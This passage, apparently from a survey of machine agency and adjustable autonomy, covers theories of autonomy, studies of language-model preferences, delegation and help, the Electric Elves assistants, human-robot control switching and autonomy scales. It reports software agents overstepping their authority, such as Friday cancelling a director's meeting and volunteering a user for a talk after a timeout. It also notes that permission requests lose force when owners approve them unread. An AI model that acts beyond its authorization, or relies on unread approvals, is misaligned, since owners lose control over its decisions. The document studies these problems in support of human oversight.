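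Producing oneself is not quite enough for agency. A candle flame keeps itself going for a while, but nobody would call it an agent. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde therefore proposed three conditions:

- Individuality: the system itself produces or maintains the boundary between it and its environment.
- Normativity: some outcomes are good or bad for the system because of what it needs to continue.
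- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its activity and doesn't merely undergo what happens to it.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, it would die without food, and it moves itself. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from within her, but they aren't actions because they serve no norm of hers. A nurse's care serves the patient's needs, but it isn't the patient's action because the patient isn't the source of it.

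This gives a different answer to the designer-origin objection. Even if a scientist assembled a bacterium from chemicals, she couldn't decide that sugar was bad for it, because whether sugar was bad would depend on how the bacterium kept itself alive. Barandiaran (2003), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, applies the same reasoning to evolution. He rejects the theory that a trait's function depends on its evolutionary history, because history, like an outside observer's interpretation, is a source of norms external to the organism. He argues that function depends on how the trait contributes to the organism's self-maintenance now.

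D fails these conditions. Its designer decided where it begins and ends, and a bad purchase hurts its owner but doesn't affect whether D keeps running. Suppose D had to pay for its own server from its earnings, and the server shut down when the money ran out. A bad purchase could then end D's existence, so D would have something like a stake in its decisions, but it still wouldn't produce or repair any of its own parts. Tomczyk points out that the designer always draws the boundary of an artificial system, although she thinks such a system could meet the conditions without being biologically alive, if anyone managed to build one.

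*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the conditions to language models and concludes that they are automata. A model depends on people to maintain it, and it is hard to say whether "the system" is the text, the parameters or the hardware. Its standards come from a measure of error that its trainers chose. It mostly reacts to prompts, though Barandiaran and Almendros grant that it becomes more of a source of its own activity when its output is fed back to it and it is given tools. They also argue that a model doesn't notice its own mistakes unless someone asks. That evidence is weaker now, because models trained to reason in steps often correct themselves unasked, but they still do so by a standard their trainers chose.

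Requiring self-maintenance may seem wrong in the case of a person who gives her life for a cause. Barandiaran and Almendros can partly accommodate her, because they allow that a person can maintain an identity made up of habits and commitments, as well as her body. The requirement is also awkward for most artificial agents, because an owner who wants bolts has little reason to want a program designed above all to keep itself running.

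### Reflecting on one's own motives

Many theories of personal autonomy hold that a motive becomes a person's own when she endorses it on reflection, wherever it came from. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained this in terms of desires about one's own desires. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette but also wish she didn't want it.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, build on such theories to argue that current AI systems are not fully autonomous. They require that an agent can set and modify its own goals, has a real choice among worthwhile options, and can reflect on its values and revise them. They illustrate the second requirement with Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit whose only choice is whether to drink a drop of water now or later. They place current AI near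 the lower end of a spectrum, alongside a vehicle that navigates without a driver.

One argument is that AI systems resemble people formed by an oppressive upbringing, because training imposes values on them that they can't critically revise. The comparison is only partly convincing. Oppression overrides what a child would otherwise have wanted, but a network starts training with random parameters and has no goals to override. The comparison fits later training better, when developers alter a model that already has settled tendencies. Since any upbringing imposes values at first, the argument depends mainly on the claim that AI systems can't revise theirs.

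Suppose that D could inspect its own drives, noticed that its thrift led it to buy bolts that break, and weakened that drive. This would be a simple kind of self-revision, but D would be judging thrift by its other drive, security of supply, which also came from the designer. A person who reflects is in a similar position, because she judges each of her values by others she already has. Frankfurt's critics have long asked why a desire about a desire should have more authority than the original one. Formosa and colleagues mention critics who add that reflection must take place free of oppression, which makes the origins of motives matter again.

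The philosopher Daniel Dennett, like Covrigaru and Lindsay, makes autonomy depend on how observers describe a system. As Tomczyk summarizes his view, it is pointless to ask whether the autonomy is genuine. Formosa and colleagues reply that the apparent goals of such systems reflect only what people programmed and trained them to do. Dennett's approach may help an owner predict her program, but it would not tell her whether the program deserves respect for its choices, which is one reason Formosa and colleagues care about full autonomy.

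### Robots that choose what to practice

Research on intrinsically motivated learning shows how much behavior a single built-in motive can produce. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot is rewarded for a task somebody chose, such as picking up a cup. An intrinsically motivated robot is rewarded for something like novelty or growing competence, and it picks its own activities to get more of that reward.

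Novelty alone makes a poor reward. A robot that seeks surprises may spend all its time watching random noise, which never stops being surprising and never teaches it anything. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, rewarded progress in learning. In simplified form, let $e_k(t)$ be the robot's recent average error when it predicts the results of activity $k$. The reward is the amount by which that error has fallen over a period $\tau$:

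$$r_k(t) = e_k(t-\tau) - e_k(t).$$

If the robot's error has fallen from 30 to 20, the reward is 10. An activity the robot has already mastered gives no reward because the error stays near 0, and pure noise gives none because the error stays high.

In one experiment, a simulated robot could drive around a room and make sounds at different pitches, and it tried to predict its distance from a toy. Sounds in one range made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was always zero. Sounds in a second range made the toy stand still, so the distance depended on how the robot moved. Sounds in a third range made the toy move at random. The robot concentrated first on the sounds that brought the toy to it, which were the easiest to learn about, and then on those that stopped the toy. It largely ignored the sounds that made the toy move at random. In a second experiment, a physical robot on a baby's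 play mat also moved from easy activities to harder ones.

Nobody told the robot which sound to practice or when to move on, but its designers built in its curiosity and arranged the room so that there was something to learn. The table shows how the robot fares on several accounts of autonomy.

| Account | Satisfied? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Yes | Its experience increasingly determines its behavior |
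| Luck and d'Inverno | Probably | It selects activities to satisfy a standing drive |
| Covrigaru and Lindsay | Doubtful | All its activities serve one drive |
| Totschnig | No | It can't change that drive |
| Self-maintenance | No | Its learning does nothing to keep it in existence |
| Reflection | No | It can't examine or reject its curiosity |

The second verdict is only "probably" because the robot chooses among actions without representing a goal such as "stop the toy". Later robots of this kind set themselves explicit goals, so they fit Luck and d'Inverno's account better.

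### Do language models have motives of their own?

D's programmer wrote a list of drives into it, whereas the developers of a language model adjust its parameters until its output scores well, and the model acquires various dispositions along the way. To count as motivations in Luck and d'Inverno's sense, these dispositions should be lasting, lead the model to adopt goals that nobody gave it, and influence how it pursues them.

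There is some evidence that they last. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that the choices of more capable models fitted a consistent ranking more closely. But the models only had to state their preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten providers start work on whichever task they chose. One experiment offered a short and a long version of the same task. At the same length of output, models generally chose the short version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors.

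In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Wang and colleagues scored the questions on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, on which a lead of $d$ points gives a probability of winning of

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

The most and least popular kinds of question were typically more than 600 points apart, so a model would pick the more popular kind about 97 percent of the time. Questions lost 310 points when the asker would not welcome the honest answer, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven.

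Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences. For example, nearly every model's favorite questions were ones designed to elicit the kind of text that models produce when they are free to write about anything. Wang and colleagues call this a preference for leisure, but the models may have favored these questions because they were better written. A language model helped write the 20 "leisure" questions, whereas the others came from a public website, and the same study found that models prefer well-written questions.

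A consistent preference also may not motivate a model to do anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven language models rank outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4 percent of further choices. The models then wrote essays and other texts for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Three other language models compared the texts without knowing which outcome the sponsor had promised to fund.

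| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort, against not urged | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome, against no named outcome | 40.5% |

Offering a model what it said it preferred made no detectable difference. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they wrote worse texts for harmful causes, which suggests that they didn't simply ignore the promise. The study tested only writing and translation, so preferences might still affect other kinds of work.

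The way researchers ask also affects what they find. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), many models consistently choose a neutral answer in concrete cases when allowed to, and the match between those choices and their stated values then falls to around zero or below. A forced choice can thus make indifference look like a preference. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) raises the further problem that a stable average may conceal several different rankings. If a model prefers cheap suppliers in seven conversations out of ten and reliable ones in the other three, it prefers cheap ones on average but may act on the opposite preference in any given conversation.

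In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) looked more directly for goals that nobody had assigned. He told agents built on six models that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, with memory that persisted between cycles. In 7 of the 18 runs the agent set itself a project, in 4 it ran experiments on its own thinking, and in 7 it philosophized about its own nature. One agent based on OpenAI's o3 invented a variant of an algorithm modeled on ants' scent trails, wrote a program to test it and looked for bugs, although it had no way to run the code. The agents set themselves projects in all six runs with OpenAI's models and philosophized in all three with Anthropic's Opus 4.1.

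Szeider's agents formed goals that weren't in their instructions, but the instructions encouraged some goals more than others. The prompt described each agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. Most of the models ran with little or no randomness in their output, which may explain some of the consistency between runs. However, xAI's Grok 4 showed all three patterns even with the randomness set to zero. Three short runs per model can't show whether the goals would last for weeks. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the training data.

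On this evidence, language models have lasting dispositions that affect what they do when their instructions leave a choice open, which is part of what Luck and d'Inverno mean by motivation. There is much less evidence that models work harder for what they prefer. An agent that buys bolts for the workshop would therefore mostly resemble version B, because its main goals would still come from the owner. It might prefer to do some parts of the job first, but she would probably notice only when her instructions didn't specify the order.

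If Wang and colleagues are right that nobody intended some of these preferences, the first premise of the designer-origin objection is false for them, because no designer chose them. But that doesn't make them the model's own in Frankfurt's sense. A woman's fear of spiders doesn't come from a designer either, and she may still wish she didn't have it.

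## How can an agent's autonomy be varied while it works?

An agent's owner can decide how much of a task to leave to it, and can change this while it is working. Researchers call this adjustable or variable autonomy. For example, a workshop owner might let version B of the bolt program buy from any supplier in an ordinary month, but require her approval for every order while money is short. The agent's designer has to decide whether the owner, the program or both may change the level of autonomy, whether they may raise it as well as lower it, and what evidence should prompt a change.

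*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes several rules that earlier systems used to decide when to hand a decision to a person. Some agents did so when they expected a better result, and others when they were uncertain, when a mistake could cause serious harm, or when they lacked the ability to decide. These rules can conflict. If B can't tell which of two suppliers is cheaper by a few cents, a rule based on uncertainty would have it interrupt the owner, while a rule based on harm would let it pick either one.

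### A share of the decision

A program that adjusts autonomy needs some way to represent it. K. Suzanne Barber and Cheryl Martin proposed one in the late 1990s, based on what Luck and colleagues call the weak view. Barber and Martin define an agent's autonomy with respect to a goal as the degree to which it decides how to pursue that goal without intervention from others.

Barber and Martin (2002), in *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, reach this definition by distinguishing three kinds of intervention. Other agents can change an agent's environment, change its beliefs, or take part in deciding which goals and subgoals it pursues. No agent is free from all three, but Barber and Martin treat only the last as a direct limit on autonomy. A supplier that raises its prices changes B's environment, and one that sends a catalog changes B's beliefs, but B still decides what to buy. If the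 owner tells B which supplier to use, she has made part of the decision herself.

Castelfranchi would probably object that a lying supplier can steer B's decision without formally taking part in it. In *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for dynamic multi-agent organizational change*, Martin and Barber (2006) accept that influence over beliefs affects autonomy indirectly, but argue that an agent still interprets the information for itself. Their measure is therefore useful to an owner who wants to know who has the authority to decide, but much less useful to someone worried about manipulation.

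The measure applies to one goal at a time. Barber and Martin think this settles most of the argument about whether thermostats are autonomous, because a thermostat is autonomous in keeping a room at the set temperature but not in choosing that temperature. People who disagree about its overall autonomy are disagreeing about which goal matters more.

Martin and Barber represent each arrangement by three sets $(D, G, C)$. The agents in $D$ make the decisions, $G$ contains the goals they decide about, and the agents in $C$ must carry the decisions out. An agent in $C$ but not $D$ is "command-driven", meaning it only follows orders. An agent alone in $D$ has sole control. Between these extremes, several agents decide by consensus. A presentation by Barber, Martin and Graser (2002) places the three styles on a scale from 0 (command-driven) to 1 (sole control).

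Suppose three workshops each have a copy of version B, and the copies place a joint order to get a discount. If they have an equal say, each holds

$$\frac{1}{|D|} = \frac{1}{3}$$

of the decision. If the third copy loses its internet connection, the other two can carry on with a half each, and if another drops out, the last one has sole control. Each copy keeps its own goal of a full shelf throughout. Martin and Barber deliberately separate an agent's commitment to a goal from any agreement about who decides how to pursue it, so a partnership can end without its members giving up their goals.

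Martin and Barber's full scheme also allows unequal shares, but an agent's share of the decision does not always match its power over the outcome. Suppose the three copies have 40, 40 and 20 percent of the votes and a simple majority wins. Any two copies can outvote the third, so the copy with 20 percent has as much power as each of the others. If the shares are 60, 20 and 20 percent, the first copy decides everything. To work out each copy's power, we therefore need to know the voting rule as well as the shares. Martin and Barber leave the rule open so that agents can either vote or negotiate.

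In *Sensible Agents* (Barber, Goel and colleagues, 2000), agents manage radars on a group of naval ships. Radars interfere with one another if they are close together and use similar frequencies. An agent with sole control over its radar looks for a free frequency and treats the other ships' frequencies as fixed. A "master" agent picks its own frequency and then assigns one to each follower, which can report any remaining interference. In a consensus group, every agent makes a plan for the whole group and estimates how much interference the plan would leave. The group adopts the plan with the lowest estimate.

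This procedure gives every agent an equal part, but the group carries out only one agent's plan. Each agent also bases its estimates on its own model of where the other ships are, so an agent with an outdated model could propose a bad plan, estimate that it would cause no interference, and have it chosen.

In later experiments, Martin and Barber found that no single arrangement worked best in every situation. Agents that could change arrangements while working performed better than agents with a fixed or random arrangement. All the agents had the same abilities, so the benefit didn't come from giving decisions to more competent agents. When a person and a program share a task, though, a difference in competence is often the main reason for moving a decision from one to the other.

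### What the owner hands over

An agent's share of a decision doesn't measure how precisely the owner has specified the task. That requires a theory of delegation, which Falcone and Castelfranchi set out in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*. As in their account of dependence, a task is an action paired with its result. Delegating an action also delegates some result of it, and delegating a result also delegates at least one action that would produce it, even if the owner doesn't know which one.

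Delegation can be weak or strict. Suppose the supplier's driver always counts the bolts on the shelf for his own records, and the owner, who can see his figures, stops counting them herself. She wants the count, believes he can and will do it in time, and prefers to leave it to him. This is weak delegation, because she relies on something the driver would do anyway, and he may not know that she does. If she asks him to count the bolts and he agrees, the delegation is strict. Each then knows what the other expects, and he is committed to doing it. The difference matters for adjustable autonomy because the owner can't tell the driver to count more carefully until they have an agreement she can change.

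A task can also be closed or open. In closed delegation, the owner specifies everything and the agent only executes it. Version A's task is closed, since its programmer fixed both when to order and how much. In open delegation, the owner specifies only a result or a general kind of action, and the agent works out the rest, as version B does. An instruction such as "reorder if necessary" is open in another way, because the agent must decide whether reordering is necessary. Falcone and Castelfranchi call the decisions left to an agent its discretion.

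Owners may leave tasks open out of laziness or lack of skill, but they also often can't know in advance which supplier will have bolts on the day, so somebody with current information has to decide. Falcone and Castelfranchi add that delegation to an autonomous agent is never completely closed, because the agent must at least monitor and adjust its own actions as it performs them. If the owner delegates parts of a large plan to several agents and leaves each part open, nobody may know the whole plan, although at least one agent knows each part.

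The owner must also assign the job of checking whether the task has succeeded. There are four ways to do this:

- She can check for herself that the bolts have arrived.
- She can have B check.
- She can ask a third party, such as the foreman.
- She can leave the result unchecked.

Agents can also differ in initiative. B chooses when to order without waiting for a command, which Falcone and Castelfranchi count as one form of initiative. Another form is offering help that nobody asked for, as B would if it warned the owner that her drill bits were running low.

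An agent becomes more autonomous from its client when the client specifies less, checks less, or leaves it more decisions. The client can loosen one of these controls while tightening another. For example, she might let the agent choose any supplier but start inspecting every delivery. It would then be hard to say whether the agent's autonomy had gone up or down overall.

In this paper, Falcone and Castelfranchi use "executive autonomy" for carrying out a plan that someone else has fully specified. They call the freedom to choose the means "planning autonomy", though Castelfranchi elsewhere calls it "executive autonomy".

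### When help goes beyond the request

An agent that accepts a task can interpret it more or less generously. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five kinds of help. Version B can offer little beyond literal help, because it doesn't know why the owner wants bolts. Suppose she now gives it access to her job calendar and accounts, and software that can reason about them, then asks it to order 100 bolts from her usual supplier for a job on Friday.

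| Kind of help | What B does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Orders 100 bolts from the usual supplier | The supplier can't deliver by Friday |
| Overhelp | Also orders the washers that the job needs | The foreman has already bought washers |
| Critical | Orders the same bolts from a faster supplier | The owner knows that this firm's bolts break |
| Critical overhelp | Orders bolts from the faster supplier, and washers too | Either of the last two problems |
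| Hyper-critical | Orders nothing, because the purchase would use up the rent money | The owner has already borrowed the rent |

In overhelp, the agent adds something to the plan but leaves the rest unchanged. In critical help, the agent changes the plan but still gets the result the owner asked for. In hyper-critical help, the agent gives up at least part of that result to protect one of the owner's interests that she overlooked.

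All of this can lead to what Falcone and Castelfranchi call collaborative conflict. The owner and B both want what is good for her, but B didn't do what she wanted it to do. They give two reasons she might object. The first is that B has damaged her plans. The problem with the washers is poor coordination, since B didn't know what the foreman was doing. With the weak bolts, she and B disagree about results, because B expected the bolts to work and she knows better. The second reason is that B has exceeded its role. Even if canceling the order was wise, she may not have authorized B to cancel anything.

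Falcone and Castelfranchi think most of these conflicts end quickly, because the client usually expects some initiative and has entitled the agent to take it. An agent is entitled to do something when both sides know that the client is committed not to oppose it or be surprised by it. The owner could prevent many disputes by telling B beforehand that it may change the supplier but not the amount. But whatever the owner permits, the more capable an agent is of finding better solutions, the more likely it is to do something its client didn't expect.

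### Trust and adjustment from both sides

Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, argue that both the owner and the agent can increase or reduce the agent's autonomy.

| | More autonomy for B | Less autonomy for B |
|---|---|---|
| The owner changes it | She stops approving orders after three good months | She starts approving orders after a late delivery |
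| B changes it | It switches supplier because the usual one has closed and she is away | It asks her to choose between two grades of steel |

They trace the owner's changes to a crisis of trust, when her earlier estimate of B no longer seems right. B's changes come from a disagreement with her about how much trust it deserves. It may be more or less confident than she is in its abilities or in the circumstances. B asks about the steel, for example, because the owner has trusted it with a choice it doesn't think it can make well.

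Trust needs to be fairly specific for this to work. In their earlier paper, Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that a client who delegates an open task has to trust the agent's ability to find a plan, choose among alternatives, persist and check its own results. She may trust some of these abilities but not others. An owner who trusts B to compare prices but not to judge the strength of steel should specify the grade and leave the price to B. The cause of a failure also matters. If a flood delayed the delivery, the owner has learned very little about B, so she has no good reason to start requiring her approval for its orders.

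The owner can grant or withhold B's right to adjust its own autonomy. Falcone and Castelfranchi call an agent's freedom to reopen the negotiation "meta-autonomy". Without it, B could only try to choose the steel or fail to place the order.

### The Electric Elves

Scerri and colleagues discovered how difficult it is to pass decisions back and forth between people and software when they built the Electric Elves, a team of software assistants that a University of Southern California research group used for over six months in the early 2000s. Each person had an assistant called Friday, which could reschedule a meeting if its user was running late, volunteer the user to give a talk, and order lunch. It tracked people partly by GPS and contacted them on handheld devices and phones. Friday often had too little information to determine what its user intended, but asking every time would have annoyed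 them.

The first version of Friday learned from examples. Whenever a decision came up, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked its user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From the answers it learned two decision trees, which are branching series of tests. It used one to decide what to do and the other to decide when to ask.

Early tests went well, but when a user didn't answer, Friday waited indefinitely while other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers therefore added a time limit. If the user said nothing for five minutes, Friday decided for itself. Everyday use then produced some dramatic failures:

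- One Friday canceled its user's meeting with the division director, because it had generalized too far from its examples.
- Another canceled the group's weekly research meeting by mistake when its user didn't answer in time.
- One Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- The Friday that canceled the meeting with the director also volunteered its user for a talk he didn't want to give. It had overgeneralized from a few examples here too, and the time limit had passed.

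When the user didn't respond within the time limit, the decision passed to Friday, even though Friday was no better at making it than before. In the 50 postponements, Friday correctly applied a rule it had learned but didn't account for the total inconvenience to everyone else.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a planned sequence of steps, which they called a transfer-of-control strategy. The strategy $H(5)A$ gives the human five minutes to answer and then lets the agent decide. A strategy can also include a step $\mathcal{D}$, which changes the team's arrangements to allow more time, for example by postponing the meeting.

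To compare strategies, the agent estimates how good each party's decision would be, how soon the person is likely to answer, and what the delay costs the team. For a strategy that asks a person and takes the decision back at time $T$, the expected value is

$$EU = \int_0^T P(t)\,[Q_H(t) - W(t)]\,dt + \left(\int_T^\infty P(t)\,dt\right)[Q_A(T) - W(T)].$$

Here $P(t)$ is the probability density of an answer at time $t$, $Q_H$ and $Q_A$ are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and $W$ is the loss from waiting. The first term covers cases where the human answers in time, and the second covers cases where the agent has to decide.

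In an invented example, Friday asks its user five minutes before a meeting whether she will attend. Her decision is worth 10 and Friday's guess is worth 2. She has an even chance of answering before the meeting starts and, if she hasn't, an 80 percent chance of answering in the next 15 minutes. Keeping everyone waiting in the room for those 15 minutes subtracts 12, and postponing the meeting subtracts 2. To keep the sums simple, we subtract the full amount even if she answers early.

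| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Friday decides at once | 2 |
| Ask, then decide after 5 minutes | $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 2 = 6$ |
| Ask, keep everyone waiting 15 more minutes, then decide | $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (8.4 - 12) = 3.2$ |
| Ask, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, then decide | $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (8.4 - 2) = 8.2$ |

The extra 15 minutes have a value of $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 2 = 8.4$. Postponing is the best option here, and it remains better than the five-minute limit as long as the penalty for postponing is less than 6.4. The penalty might be higher than that for a meeting with the division director. The original time limit was the same for every meeting, regardless of this penalty.

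The new version chose among strategies using Markov decision processes, a mathematical method for planning a series of actions whose results are uncertain. Because it planned ahead, it could calculate that one long postponement was better than 50 short ones. It ran around the clock for several months and made many thousands of decisions about autonomy. Scerri and colleagues report that these decisions were consistently sensible, although all three were among the system's designers and users.

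In experiments on the model, the agent acted most independently when the penalty for changing the team's arrangements was either very low or very high, and less independently in between. This is probably because the agent can postpone without consulting anyone when the penalty is very low, and cannot postpone while it waits for the user's answer when the penalty is too high.

### Switching control between an operator and a robot

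Friday's users had minutes to respond, but a person driving a robot may have only seconds. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, studied robots for places such as collapsed buildings. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, workers drove robots entirely by remote control because the industry did not trust the robots' autonomous abilities.

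In this research, operators could steer the robot with a joypad or click a point on a map and let it drive there by itself. The study compared two ways of switching between these modes. Only the operator could switch in a human-initiative system, while the control software could switch too in a mixed-initiative system. The software monitored how well the task was going and combined this with expert knowledge and simple information about the context.

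Chiou and colleagues ran one experiment with a simulated robot and another with a real one, both based on disaster response. They found that operators who could switch modes navigated better than those who had to stay in one. In the simulation, navigation improved further when the software could also switch modes. This also reduced the operators' workload and improved their performance on a second task, mentally rotating three-dimensional objects.

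Two difficulties appeared with the real robot. First, the software didn't take enough account of context. For example, it could misclassify an operator who slows down to look for a survivor as one who is struggling. Second, the operator and the software sometimes competed for control. The same group had found in earlier work that operators switch modes partly out of preference, not only because performance has dropped. An operator taking back control is therefore not reliable evidence that the autonomous mode was failing.

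An unmanned aircraft could crash if its autopilot and operator try to steer in different directions at once. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008), who give this example in *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture*, propose software that treats such conflicts as incompatible claims on a resource, in this case the steering, and reassigns the resource before anything goes wrong. They planned to test the idea on a ground vehicle that searches for fires.

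Mercier and colleagues also criticize most earlier studies for having the agent accept an operator's commands without evaluating them, even though operators make mistakes too. They think the operator should generally keep control over the agent. But if the agent can recognize that an order is physically impossible or would break a safety rule, it has a good reason to question the order.

### Can an agent tell when it should ask?

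An agent that decides when to hand over control needs to know when its own judgment is poor. Suppose asking the owner costs 2 in lost time and a wrong order costs 50. If $p$ is the probability that B's order is wrong, B should ask whenever

$$50p > 2,$$

that is, whenever it has more than a 4 percent chance of being wrong. Suppose the real chance is 20 percent but B puts it at 1 percent. B orders without asking and expects to lose 0.5 on average, when the true average loss is 10. Whatever B doesn't know about the supplier may both lead it to the wrong choice and make it confident. The first version of Friday had this weakness, because it learned when to ask from the same few examples that taught it what to do.

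Leaving the decision to the owner doesn't completely solve the problem. She would have to notice when B was going wrong, and she may have delegated the task because B has information she lacks.

In *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy*, Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi give a robot a measure of trust in itself. The robot models its user's beliefs and goals to decide how to interpret a request, and it learns how reliable its models are. They designed an experiment in which the robot's ability to read its user gradually gets worse, aiming to show that a robot that learns how far to trust itself can still keep its user satisfied.

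This replaces the problem with one for which evidence may be easier to get. B can use a record of how often similar guesses were right, even if it can't tell whether its present guess about the owner is right. But B has to find out afterwards whether it was right, and recognize which cases are similar. If a weak bolt takes two years to break, B could place hundreds of bad orders before its trust in itself began to fall.

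A simpler precaution is to make some handovers independent of the agent's confidence. Scerri and colleagues added safety constraints that let users forbid Friday certain actions or require others, because users sometimes wanted to ensure that particular decisions came to them. The owner of B could likewise require approval for every order over 200. This would help even when B might be wrong about the bolts, because it can hardly be wrong about the size of the bill. The rule is crude, since it holds up large routine orders and lets small bad ones through.

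Many agents built on language models similarly ask for permission before they delete files or spend money. The protection this gives depends on whether the person reads the requests. If B sends the owner 40 requests a day, she may start approving them without reading them. By Barber and Martin's measure, she would still have a decisive share in every order, but in practice B would be making the decisions.

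## Can autonomy be graded or measured?

Engineers have graded machines' autonomy on numbered scales since the 1970s. Besides Barber and Martin's measure, researchers have tried to calculate autonomy from a system's behavior, assess it from a program's code, and estimate it from records of use.

### Who decides and who is told

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed the best-known scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Divers were reaching the limit of the depths where they could work safely, and nobody could yet build a robot to replace them, so a person and a computer had to share the work. The table gives the ten levels roughly as Sheridan later restated them, using an order for bolts as the example task.

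| Level | What the program does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, so the owner decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists every possible order |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one order |
| 5 | Places the recommended order if she approves |
| 6 | Places it unless she vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Places it and always tells her afterwards |
| 8 | Places it and tells her only if she asks |
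| 9 | Places it and tells her only if it decides that she should know |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores her |

The scale combines several kinds of difference. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how far the program narrows the options, levels 5 and 6 differ in whether an order needs the owner's consent, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the owner is told afterwards. A program that needs approval for large orders but not for small ones would be at two levels at once.

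The scale also does not measure how much the program works out for itself. Version A, which orders by a fixed rule and reports only when asked, is at level 8. Version C learns from experience but is only at level 5 if it has to submit every order for approval.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the single scale with four, one each for gathering information, analyzing it, deciding and acting. The next table compares two programs that both leave the decision to the owner.

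| Function | An adviser | An order clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: reads the shelf sensor and price lists | Low: she counts the bolts |
| Analyzing it | High: forecasts next month's use | Low: she makes the forecast |
| Deciding | Low: she chooses the order | Low: she chooses the order |
| Acting | Low: she phones the supplier | High: sends the order, chases it and pays |

A single number would hide the difference between these programs, which matters when something goes wrong. If the adviser's sensor fails, the owner may order the wrong amount because she has stopped counting bolts herself. Parasuraman and colleagues emphasize that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing it, so they wanted designers to choose each level mainly by its effect on the person, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

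### Why the standard for cars avoids the word "autonomous"

SAE International, an engineering association, publishes the most widely used scale for road vehicles in its standard J3016.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most gives warnings or momentary help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises constantly |
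| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Takes over when asked |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and reaches safety by itself if something fails | Nothing in those conditions |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could drive | Nothing |

The levels depend on how much of the driving the system does, who has to deal with a failure, and how limited the conditions are, not on how well the system drives. A slow shuttle that carries passengers around a campus with no attendant is level 4, while a car that can steer itself across a continent is level 2 if the driver has to watch the road. A level also applies to a particular feature of a car, so the same car may be level 3 in a traffic jam and level 0 on a country road.

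J3016 uses the term "driving automation" and advises against "autonomous" for two reasons. First, "autonomous" suggests a self-sufficient vehicle, but some automated cars rely on data from other vehicles or from a control center. The standard recommends calling these "cooperative" instead. Second, autonomy in law means self-government, whereas even the most advanced car follows its algorithms and its users' commands. The passenger still chooses the destination, so the car has at most executive autonomy in Castelfranchi's terms.

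### The case against levels

In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop debating definitions of levels of autonomy. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) reports that the task force heard from several organizations that hoped to base new designs on such levels. The task force unanimously found the definitions irrelevant to the department's real problems.

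The task force thought that planners had misread Sheridan's levels. The levels describe how a person and a machine are dividing the work, but planners had used them as a roadmap on which each vehicle should reach a higher level than the last. On a real mission, the division of work changes constantly and differs between functions. A drone may hold its course by itself while a person aims its camera and the two plan the route together, so no single level describes the drone.

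Bradshaw and colleagues add that autonomy has at least two dimensions: self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. Engineers let NASA's early Mars rovers do less by themselves than the rovers could, because a mistake would have been so expensive. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite mistake, over-trust, is leaving a machine free to act in situations it can't handle, as the owner would if she let version B choose the steel for a crane.

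Bradshaw and colleagues associate Luck's definition of autonomy, generating one's own goals, with self-sufficiency. That seems wrong, because Luck and his colleagues insist that an autonomous agent may need other people's help. Having goals of one's own is closer to self-directedness, or is perhaps a third dimension.

Some of their other objections show only that scales are incomplete, and an incomplete scale could still be useful. For example, levels give designers little guidance, and they leave out teamwork, although a capable machine that can't tell its partners what it is doing may cause more trouble than a weaker one that can. A more serious objection is that the levels aren't consistently in order, since it is often unclear which of two actions shows more autonomy. For instance, it is unclear whether a program that picks only the supplier ranks above or below one that picks only the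 amount.

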